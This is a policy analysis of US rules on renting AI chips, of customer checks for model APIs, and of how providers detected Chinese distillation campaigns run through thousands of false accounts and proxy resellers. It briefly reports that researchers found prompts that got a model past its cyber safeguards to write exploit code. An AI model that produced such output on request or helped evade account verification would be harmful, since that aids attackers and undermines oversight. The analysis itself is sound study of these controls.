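An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it 15,832 TPP. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or five Nvidia racks of 72 B200s each.

Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, so dividing the threshold by 16 gives the speed available for training, which is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40 percent of capacity, the customer gets 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or ten and a half years. If the customer could do all the work with 8-bit numbers at the same share of capacity, the run would take a little over five years.

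| H100 chips | Aggregate TPP | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | 12 million | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 158 million | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 3 days | 29 days |

The threshold is therefore very low for a rule about training the largest models. A company that wanted to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year would have to rent more than ten times the threshold. Most customers just above it could not breach the invented treaty's limit of 10²⁵ operations in less than a year. The operator would need a licence even if the customer were adapting an existing model or running a finished one for its users, because the threshold measures access to chips, not what the customer does with them. The AI Diffusion Rule had allowed shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, to each recipient every year without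 a licence.

A low threshold makes it harder to hide a large run by splitting it up. A restricted company that wanted 10,000 H100s but no more than 757 from any one operator would need 14 operators, and would have to connect their machines to train a single model. The rule counts computing across "linked data centers" together. These are sites connected by physical or digital networks so that they can operate as one, by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Fourteen sites training one model might well meet that description, but each operator would have to know about the others to realise it.

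According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule is unclear on whether a data centre operator must add together the computing power rented by separate customers. For example, if three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from one data centre, each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million.

An older provision may cover smaller customers. The Bureau now says that the October 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China or another restricted country also applies if such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The test has no minimum size. A Chinese company renting 250 of a data centre's 400 chips would have only about 4 million TPP but more than 60 percent of the total, so the supplier would have needed a licence if it knew of the arrangement when it shipped the chips.

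### The customer's customer

Restricted companies could rent through a firm in another country, so the rule covers computing that a data centre provides "for" them as well as to them. The Bureau's preamble lists three cases in which computing for a customer from an unrestricted country is covered: the customer is training AI models for a restricted company, taking part in training them, or providing models to such a company. In the third case, a Singaporean AI developer might rent 2,000 chips in Portugal, train a model for its own business and later supply it to a client in Beijing. The Portuguese operator could need a licence because of that client, even though the two have no contract.

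To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, the chip supplier must obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to the Bureau. The checks must cover whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers, so the address of each customer's headquarters is not enough. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as requiring companies to look at control as well as ownership. According to National Law Review, the Bureau wants to prevent restricted companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructurings.

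It is a red flag if a data centre refuses to discuss its customers or does not know enough about them to answer. Unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping, the Bureau will presume that it knew of a prohibited use. The November rule uses the same definition of knowledge as the 2024 proposal but also specifies which warning signs create this presumption, which gives data centres a commercial reason to check their customers. An operator in Portugal may never deal directly with the Bureau, but it will struggle to buy more Nvidia chips if it cannot tell its supplier who rents the ones it has.

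The operator may still get the answer wrong, because it relies largely on what customers tell it, and a reseller may refuse to name its own clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new contract terms that entitle them to information about their customers' business.

### What suppliers report

The data centre and the supplier keep most of the information from these checks unless the Bureau asks for it. The rule imposes two reporting duties, both attached to exceptions from the licence requirements.

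The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates, but the Bureau's summary of the rule names only the five. A supplier needs no licence under this provision if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports to the Bureau every month under new section 743.10. The report identifies the parties and their ultimate parents and, according to WilmerHale, includes detailed product information. If an American cloud company builds a data centre in Malaysia, the reports should help the Bureau track how many chips arrive there, but they would be less useful for finding out who rents them. The company would still need a licence under section 744.24 to rent out more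 than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies.

The second report does name cloud customers. A data centre needs no licence under section 744.24 to provide computing solely for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products an online shop shows its visitors. The system may only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and must not generate anything new, such as text, images or software. Anyone who relies on the exception must give the Bureau the name of the restricted company, the aggregate TPP it receives, and an account of the checks made. If a Chinese retailer rented 2,000 H100s in Portugal to run its recommendations, the Bureau would receive the retailer's name and a figure of about 32 million TPP.

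A treaty body would want much the same information from a report on a training run, but this report concerns customers who claim to be doing something else. It could help expose a company that used the exception as cover, because 100,000 chips would look excessive for a small retailer's product recommendations. The Bureau would not learn from it about a company that trained a model openly under a licence. For that, it has to rely on licence applications, in which an operator would presumably have to describe its customers to have a chance of approval.

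### Does the Bureau have the authority?

The Bureau had previously advised that the export rules did not cover renting out computing because "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity" to the user. WilmerHale says the November rule appears to expand the Bureau's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that it is unclear whether the Act supports all of the rule.

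The Bureau had lobbied for more authority by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 Act to foreign adversaries' remote use of technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. The bill has some support in both parties but had not become law by mid-November 2026. Opponents of the rule can argue that the Bureau would not have needed the bill if it already had the power. That argument has some merit, but agencies also support bills to remove doubt about powers they believe they have.

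The Bureau describes the rule as a logical extension of existing controls on selling chips to restricted companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It argues that such companies could use large amounts of computing to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or upset the military balance. The legal case is strongest when a supplier is about to ship new chips, because the licence then concerns goods crossing a border and what the buyer will do with them. It looks weaker when an operator that already has the chips takes on a Chinese customer, because calling that a transfer of the chips is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's earlier advice. If a court rejected this part of the rule, the checks that suppliers make before shipping might survive.

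The Bureau's reading of the 2023 restriction is also open to challenge. It says the words "for an entity" have always covered a data centre's main remote user, and that companies that have violated the restriction should report themselves. Yet in October 2023 it said it was concerned about Chinese use of rented computing and was still evaluating a regulatory response. According to Mondaq, that comment referred to the 2022 rules, so it does not prove that the 2023 wording excluded rentals. But it would be odd for the Bureau to say it was still evaluating a response if it thought the new restriction had solved the problem.

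Government agencies seem to have disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) notes that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of this disagreement.

### How the rules differ from the 2024 proposal

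Unlike the 2024 proposal, which aimed to identify all foreign customers, the November rule is meant to keep computing from restricted companies and requires identifying customers only as far as needed for that purpose.

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the checks | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign data centres, with chip suppliers checking that they do |
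| Customers of concern | All foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners | Restricted companies, and customers acting for or supplying them |
| Trigger for government involvement | Training of a covered model | More than 12,000,000 TPP for restricted companies |
| What the government learns | Customer's identity and details of the training run, within 15 days | Licence applications, monthly shipment reports, recommender reports |
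| Power to stop the customer | Only for malicious cyber activity | Refusal of a licence |

The November rule closes one gap in the proposal, which had exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. An Irish subsidiary that rents 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company now needs a licence. The rule also sets a threshold that operators can check against their own equipment lists, whereas the proposal depended on technical conditions that the department had not yet published.

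But the new rule would provide much less information about training. In the earlier example, a company from state A wants 10,000 chips for 90 days. If state A is China and the chips are in Malaysia, the operator needs a licence, and the Bureau can ask about the customer before the run begins. If the same company rents the chips in Virginia, section 744.24 does not require the provider to identify it or report the run. If state A is France, the data centre may have to establish that no restricted company is involved, but the rule does not then require it to report the customer or the size of the model, even for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

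## How could customer checks be extended from rented computers to model APIs?

Lawmakers could require companies that sell access to AI models to identify their customers, much as the 2024 proposal would have required of companies that rent out computers. That proposal would probably not have covered an ordinary model API. Model providers already make some checks voluntarily, but their policies differ. Most American proposals from 2026 are meant to punish companies that copy models or to help providers warn each other, and they would add few duties to identify customers.

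### Does the 2024 wording cover an API?

The 2024 proposal covered products that provide processing or other fundamental computing resources and let the customer run software that is "not predefined".

An ordinary model API arguably meets the first condition, because answering a question takes a lot of processing. It does not seem to meet the second, because the customer sends text and the provider has already chosen the model and the software that runs it. If a prompt counted as a program because it tells the model what to do, a search engine query would count too, and "not predefined" would exclude almost nothing.

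The department's explanation makes it less certain that the definition excludes model APIs. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the definition includes every service in which the customer pays a third party for access to hardware the customer does not control. It gave the example of domain name resolution, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. Customers of that service don't run their own software on it, so a definition that covers it would seem to cover model APIs too.

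In *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini infers from the wording that online business software would fall outside the definition because it performs predefined tasks, but notes that the department's examples suggest it would be covered. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, calls the definition "intentionally expansive" in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. A court would normally give the text of a regulation more weight than the explanation published with it, so the definition probably would not have covered an ordinary API.

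A fine-tuning service is harder to classify. The customer uploads examples, and the provider adjusts one of its models to imitate them. The adjusted model did not exist before, so a lawyer could argue that the customer is running software that was not predefined. However, the customer has supplied only data and still cannot install its own program.

Cloud companies also run marketplaces through which customers can use other developers' models. For example, a customer of Amazon's Bedrock service can send questions to Anthropic's Claude. The request goes to Amazon rather than to Anthropic, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The customer is still using an API, but may well be using an account that can also rent servers. If so, Amazon would have had to identify a foreign customer anyway, while Anthropic could have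 sold the same customer the same model without a check.

| Service | What the customer supplies | Does the 2024 wording cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model API | Questions | Probably not |
| API that also runs the customer's programs | Questions and programs | Probably, for the part that runs programs |
| Fine-tuning service | Training examples | Probably not |
| Marketplace model run by the cloud company | Questions | Probably not, but it may cover the customer's account |
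| Model that the customer installs on rented servers | Software and a model | Yes |

The duty to report AI training applies only to companies that rent out computers, but it covers any of their transactions, not only rentals, that could result in a foreigner training a covered model. Read literally, the draft would require Google, which both rents out computers and sells access to its own models, to report a foreign developer it knew was distilling a covered model through its API. A company that sold only API access would have no such duty. The department probably did not intend this, and nothing in its explanation suggests that it had distillation in mind.

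The department took the definition's wording from President Trump's 2021 order, so it could not easily have solved the problem by rewriting the definition. Covering APIs clearly would require the president to amend that order or issue a new one, or Congress to pass a law.

### What providers already check

Model providers have their own reasons to know something about their customers, since they want to be paid and do not want competitors to copy their models. According to CNAS, developers and cloud companies screen customers' identities at sign-up and then watch for suspicious use. A provider can typically see a customer's email address, payment card, billing address and IP address. A card and an email address show that somebody is willing to pay, but they do not establish who controls a company.

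Anthropic has strengthened verification for the kinds of access that fraudulent accounts most often exploit, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

Providers also restrict access by region. *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, published by the Atlantic Council in July 2026, compares three providers' policies. Google allows its services in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. Anthropic limits access in mainland China and Hong Kong and has reportedly acted against distillation through subsidiaries in Singapore.

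A provider can enforce a limit based only on location by checking billing and IP addresses, but these don't reveal who owns the customer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Atlantic Council. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the list restricts what the Pentagon buys, and the export rules on AI did not extend to such subsidiaries. A provider that wanted to refuse these customers would have had to ask who owned them.

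The most demanding checks come with tiered access, in which a provider reserves its most sensitive capabilities for customers it has chosen. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For Fable 5, Anthropic relied more on monitoring use than on identifying customers, and it began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

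The US government has encouraged this kind of selection. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily work with federal officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access to new models, according to S&P Global (2026). Choosing a few partners is much easier than checking everyone with an API account, and it produces a short list of organisations given access to a particular model. It leaves out the many more customers who use the general version, any of whom could train another model on its answers.

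### The proposals of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence that others were distilling their models on a large scale, and Anthropic and OpenAI named Chinese companies. The proposals that followed use three different tools:

- A duty to identify customers creates records of people and companies whom nobody yet suspects.
- Sanctions stop or discourage others from doing business with a named offender.
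- Sharing threat information lets companies and governments pass on what they already know.

The White House's first step was a memorandum, NSTM-4, which its Office of Science and Technology Policy issued on 23 April. It promised to tell companies who is distilling American models and how, to develop best practices for defence, and to explore ways of holding foreign offenders accountable. None of these measures requires a provider to identify anyone. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complains in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memorandum does not specify which legal powers the government would use.

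The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) goes further on punishment. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April. At a session on 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee moved the main work under the bill from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and it then approved the bill by 43 votes to 0. On 2 June, CNAS was still urging Congress to enact it.

According to IAPS, the bill would have the Commerce Department assess every year for three years which foreign companies had extracted capabilities from American models, and which had run networks of fraudulent accounts for users in restricted countries. A committee of government agencies would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Sellers need a licence to send a listed company goods covered by the export rules. The president could also block the companies' assets. The bill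 would create a public list of offenders and a voluntary channel for model owners to give information to the Commerce Department.

The bill would therefore produce a list of companies the government believes have done something wrong. It would not require an API provider to identify its other customers, and a provider could choose not to disclose an incident.

IAPS's earlier memo, published in March under the same main title, also concentrates on penalties. It suggests using the Entity List and a 2022 trade secrets law that could also reach anyone who gives offenders significant help, such as companies that resell access. It acknowledges that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a new interpretation. The closest it comes to customer checks is a proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop minimum defensive standards, which would include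 "access controls". Smaller providers would benefit most, because they often lack the expertise to design their own defenses.

CNAS combines all three tools but makes identity checks the weakest. It wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may exchange warning signs without breaking competition or communications privacy law, and it wants an industry forum for exchanging them quickly. Voluntary guidance for smaller developers might include how to verify business customers. The proposal for foreign intermediaries is closer to a requirement, because the Commerce Department could put a company on the Entity List if the company lacked adequate know-your-customer controls and distillers had used it to reach American models.

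Only the Atlantic Council proposes a general duty, which would require AI resellers and business customers along the whole chain to disclose their beneficial owners. It would also track individuals, so that the people behind a restricted company could not start again under another name. The proposal is based on experience with the spyware industry, in which vendors set up subsidiaries abroad to escape export controls. The comparison is inexact because spyware vendors were avoiding controls on what they sold, whereas API buyers disguise themselves from sellers who may be willing to follow the rules. This difference arguably makes checks more promising for APIs, since the company with the legal duty would usually be in the United States and have a reason to cooperate.

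| Proposal | Duty to identify customers | Sanctions | Sharing threat information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | None | To be explored | Government to companies |
| H.R. 8283 | None | Entity List, blocked assets | Voluntary, from companies to government |
| IAPS memos | Standards for access controls | Entity List, trade secrets law | Wider sharing within industry and government |
| CNAS | Voluntary guidance, pressure on foreign intermediaries | Entity List, ban on services, blocked assets | Industry forum, help from the intelligence services |
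| Atlantic Council | Disclosure of owners by resellers and business customers | Existing restrictions extended to affiliates | None specified |

In practice, sanctions and customer checks are linked. Just Security argues that private defences alone leave the offenders with little to lose, and sets out sanctions that would become harsher if they did not stop. But a ban on serving DeepSeek, one of the Chinese companies accused, helps only if a provider can tell which accounts belong to DeepSeek. Listed Chinese companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks, according to research that Just Security cites. Sanctions would give providers a strong reason to check who owns their customers, even if no law told them how.

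Sanctions may also need new legal authority. CNAS warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat answering API requests as subject to export controls, so an American provider might lawfully keep serving a company on the Entity List. CNAS recommended banning such services through an emergency order under IEEPA and passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau explicit power over API access. Ten days after CNAS published this, the Commerce Department used the export rules to cut off access to a model.

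### Nationality and the Fable 5 suspension

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models, inside or outside the United States. The company then switched both models off for everyone.

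The government was worried that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

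The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the department cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology. But the licence requirement applied to all destinations and all foreign persons, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under secretary for industry and security, later told Congress that such letters did not need the review by other agencies that licence applications receive, S&P Global reports.

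It is unclear whether the department had the power to do this. Under the export rules, a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that nothing is released to API users, because they see the model's answers but never its weights or code. The department could reply that distillation lets a user recover much of what makes the model valuable. The essay answers that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay's argument seems stronger, although Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the department's authority plausible. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

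Inside the United States, the order barred anyone who was not a citizen or lawful resident, such as a French tourist in Boston, from using Fable 5. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter also targeted sending the models outside the United States, so it may have barred an American living in Paris too. Anthropic says it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes quickly enforcing such a distinction for such widely used software as nearly impossible.

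The customer checks proposed in 2024 would not have solved this problem, because they did not require providers to record nationality and they treated anyone located in the United States as a US person. They would therefore have missed the tourist in Boston, even though the June order's restrictions would have applied to that person.

Anthropic may know that an API account belongs to an American software company, but not which of the company's employees use the model or which customers use it through the company's products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models indirectly, for example through coding tools that call the API automatically.

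The suspension is weaker evidence against customer checks in general. Anthropic had no time to prepare, and it had to sort people by nationality, which it had never needed to record. Two weeks later, it was able to restore Mythos 5 to a set of known American organisations. If a rule gave providers a year to collect each company's registered name, headquarters and parent, their task would be much easier than checking every user's nationality without notice. These details would also be closer to what a treaty body needs, because a limit on training applies to the organisation that develops a model, regardless of its employees' nationalities.

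### Choosing the customers and the threshold

A duty to check every API account would cover students and hobbyists who could not distil a large model in a lifetime of normal use. If the duty were limited to foreign customers, providers would still have to question Americans to find out who was foreign, as under the 2024 proposal. It might be better to start with organisations and heavy users of any nationality, and to add anyone who wants access to a restricted model such as Mythos 5.

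When the customer is a company, the provider should ask for its ultimate parent and the location of the parent's headquarters, as under the November export rule. The 2024 beneficial ownership test would be a poor substitute because it identifies only individuals and could miss an obvious corporate parent.

The threshold could depend on how much text a customer receives. Providers already count this in tokens, the small pieces of text by which many of them charge. CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in one stage of training its R1 model. Suppose a rule required a full identity check once a customer had received a billion tokens within a year. A developer collecting 6.4 billion tokens evenly over a year through one account would cross the threshold after about two months. If it divided the work equally among 100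 accounts, each would receive 64 million tokens, far below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not help much, because ordinary businesses also use many tokens. A company with 5,000 programmers, each receiving a million tokens a month, would pass a billion tokens in about six days. A high total can therefore justify asking who the customer is, but not assuming that the customer is distilling the model.

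Providers would therefore have to add up the use of all accounts that belong to the same customer, which requires knowing something about the accounts below the threshold. They could collect a few details from everyone who pays, such as a verified payment method and the organisation's name, and run the full check when linked accounts together exceed the threshold. The total would still be incomplete if the customer bought the same model from several sellers. CNAS gives the example of a customer that uses one OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each of which sees only the use of its own service.

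### Who checks a reseller's customers?

The company that takes a customer's order and receives the customer's requests is usually in the best position to check the customer. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, that company is Amazon. Anthropic may know little or nothing about the customer, and Amazon promises not to share users' questions and answers with the models' developers. A law that placed the duty only on developers would miss everyone who bought access through a cloud company.

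Customer checks are harder to apply to routing services. A company such as OpenRouter gives customers a single connection to many providers' models and passes each request on. It can present its own credentials to the provider, which then cannot see who sent the request. According to CNAS, OpenRouter has that information but no obligation to share it.

The law could adopt the 2024 proposal's condition that a provider may supply a reseller only if the reseller identifies its own customers. That would probably work with established routing services, since they depend on access to American models. A reseller might reasonably object to giving its customer list to a provider that competes for the same customers. It could instead keep the records and report directly to the national authority. The provider would then confirm only that the reseller had a working programme for identifying customers.

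The law would also have to define "reseller". The 2024 proposal used the term for a foreign person that passes on rented computing "in whole or in part" to others. Applied to APIs, those words could cover almost any app with an AI feature, so a small company selling a homework helper might have to verify the identity of every pupil. A narrower definition could cover only services that let customers send their own prompts in bulk and receive the model's answers largely unchanged. It would clearly include a routing service and exclude a program that uses a model only to sort incoming invoices. A general-purpose chatbot built on someone else's model would fall in between, and its provider might have to check only the heaviest users.

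None of this would work on resellers that operate without permission. CNAS describes "transfer stations", many of them apparently hosted in Hong Kong and Singapore, that sell access to American models to users in China. One lists replacing banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. Such resellers would have no reason to keep honest customer records, so the model provider would have to find them among its direct customers and close their accounts.

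## What do identity checks add to the detection of large-scale distillation?

Identity checks can help a provider see that many small accounts belong to one large customer, and they give the provider a name to ask about. They do not show what the customer does with the model's answers. The best-documented case of alleged large-scale distillation is from February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models through thousands of false accounts.

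### 24,000 accounts with about 670 exchanges each

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

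The average is small:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic did not disclose how long the campaigns lasted. If they lasted three months, 670 exchanges would be about seven a day, and many programmers probably send more than that to a coding assistant.

The average account also looks small when measured in tokens. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or about 6 million to 17 million per account. That is less than 2 percent of the threshold suggested above for a full identity check, a billion tokens a year.

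The totals for each company look very different:

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Tokens, at Lambert's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | 122 to 325 billion |

Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts. If it had used 500, each would have made about 6,800 exchanges, ten times the overall average, but received at most 170 million tokens. Moonshot's accounts would therefore also have stayed under a limit of a billion tokens per account. If Anthropic had been able to add up the tokens across each company's accounts, all three companies would have exceeded that limit.

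### Linking accounts to one owner

A provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can total their use. It can link two accounts when they share an unusual detail, such as a payment card or a registered owner, and then treat the linked accounts as one customer.

Suppose 300 accounts make 670 exchanges each. None stands out, but the provider finds that 40 share a payment card and that each of the other 260 has the same registered owner as one of those 40. Together the accounts made 201,000 exchanges, more than the minimum number Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. The provider can then compare the requests across the accounts. Anthropic published a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow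 skill.

Anthropic found that accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which suggested that somebody was spreading one workload across them.

Some shared details are weak evidence that accounts have the same owner. Thousands of students may connect from one university network, and a payment company may issue cards to hundreds of unrelated businesses. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an office network with C, a poorly designed system will chain these links and assign all three accounts to the same owner. A shared verified owner is much stronger evidence than a shared network, if the verification is sound.

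Proxy networks cause a different problem, because one reseller runs accounts that serve many customers. Linking the 20,000 accounts would lead Anthropic to the reseller, but Anthropic would still have to separate the distillers' requests from those of other customers or get the reseller's records.

### What Anthropic observed and what it inferred

Anthropic could see the accounts and requests on its own systems, but it had to infer who was behind them. Even the figure of 24,000 accounts depends on a judgement about which ones belonged to the campaigns.

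| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| What each account asked, when, and how it paid | Anthropic's own records |
| About 24,000 accounts took part | Inference from similarities between accounts |
| Three named companies were responsible | Inference from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, with some corroboration from other companies |
| The companies wanted the answers for training | Inference from the prompts and, for MiniMax, from the timing of its products |

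Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence". It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through request metadata (information sent with a request that is not part of the question). It also matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to that model.

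The links to named employees are the most convincing evidence. The timing is weaker, since any heavy user might switch quickly to a better model, and rival developers often release products at similar times. Outsiders cannot check the links or the timing, because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

Anthropic's evidence of distillation came mostly from technical traces and little of it from what customers had declared about themselves, although shared payment methods helped in the DeepSeek case. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups.

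OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, is more cautious about its evidence. It describes activity that began in early July as "consistent with" adversarial distillation and discusses attribution separately. In November, OpenAI attributed some attempts to DeepSeek and others to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. A verified name would not show whether someone linked to a company was acting on its orders or independently.

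### The September advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They alleged that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

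The agencies recommend that AI companies take three immediate actions: look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks; subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers; and share intelligence with cloud companies and resellers. Later in their advice, they also recommend stronger verification of account holders and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions with business-sized use, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

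The agencies' sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but do not explain how anyone traced the requests. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. A developer can run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account, so API customer records would not show that use.

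The agencies also allege that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out more than three months after Anthropic announced stronger verification. If the allegation is true, the new checks did not stop Moonshot from getting access.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The Chinese embassy had called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a further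 accusation from Anthropic in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

The ministry's defence of distillation leaves much of the accusation unanswered, because Anthropic and the US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate. They object to the false accounts and the evasion of regional limits. The ministry addresses the regional limits in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, where it complains that American AI companies abuse their market power by putting overly broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements. Anthropic would refuse a Chinese developer that gave its real name, which may explain why the developer would use a proxy, but the accounts would still be false.

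### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The US agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. Researchers are less sure, including some who want tougher measures against distillation.

Wildeford and Bearman recommend identity checks for API customers, especially heavy users. But their *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* calls the amount of capability that distillation transfers "unclear and disputed". Training on another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training, and it does not always improve the resulting model. They also credit Chinese companies with advances of their own. According to the Brookings Institution, as cited by Just Security, large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers approach American performance with far less computing power.

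CNAS considers distillation a serious threat but says nobody can yet measure its effect. To do so, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. But the model and its training data are private, the distilled answers are scattered among several American companies, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not isolate the effect either, because Chinese models' relatively good performance at coding could result from distillation or from their developers concentrating on commercially useful skills.

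CNAS argues that capable companies in a competitive market would not bother with distillation unless it benefited them. This argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the companies expected distillation to be worth what they spent on it, which may have been little.

CNAS also overstates the scale. It claims that even a third of the tokens taken from Claude would exceed the 6.4 billion in one of R1's training datasets by "orders of magnitude". By its own figures, a third would be 8 to 21 times as many. DeepSeek's actual share of the exchanges was about 1 percent, so at Lambert's rate it received fewer tokens from Claude than that dataset contained. DeepSeek may have taken more from other providers, or extracted especially useful answers, but the February figures do not show that Claude supplied most of R1's training data.

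A treaty body would face the same uncertainty. It could learn from linked accounts that a company had collected billions of tokens from a foreign model, but not how much computing the company saved or whether its own model improved.

### What a verified name can and cannot tell

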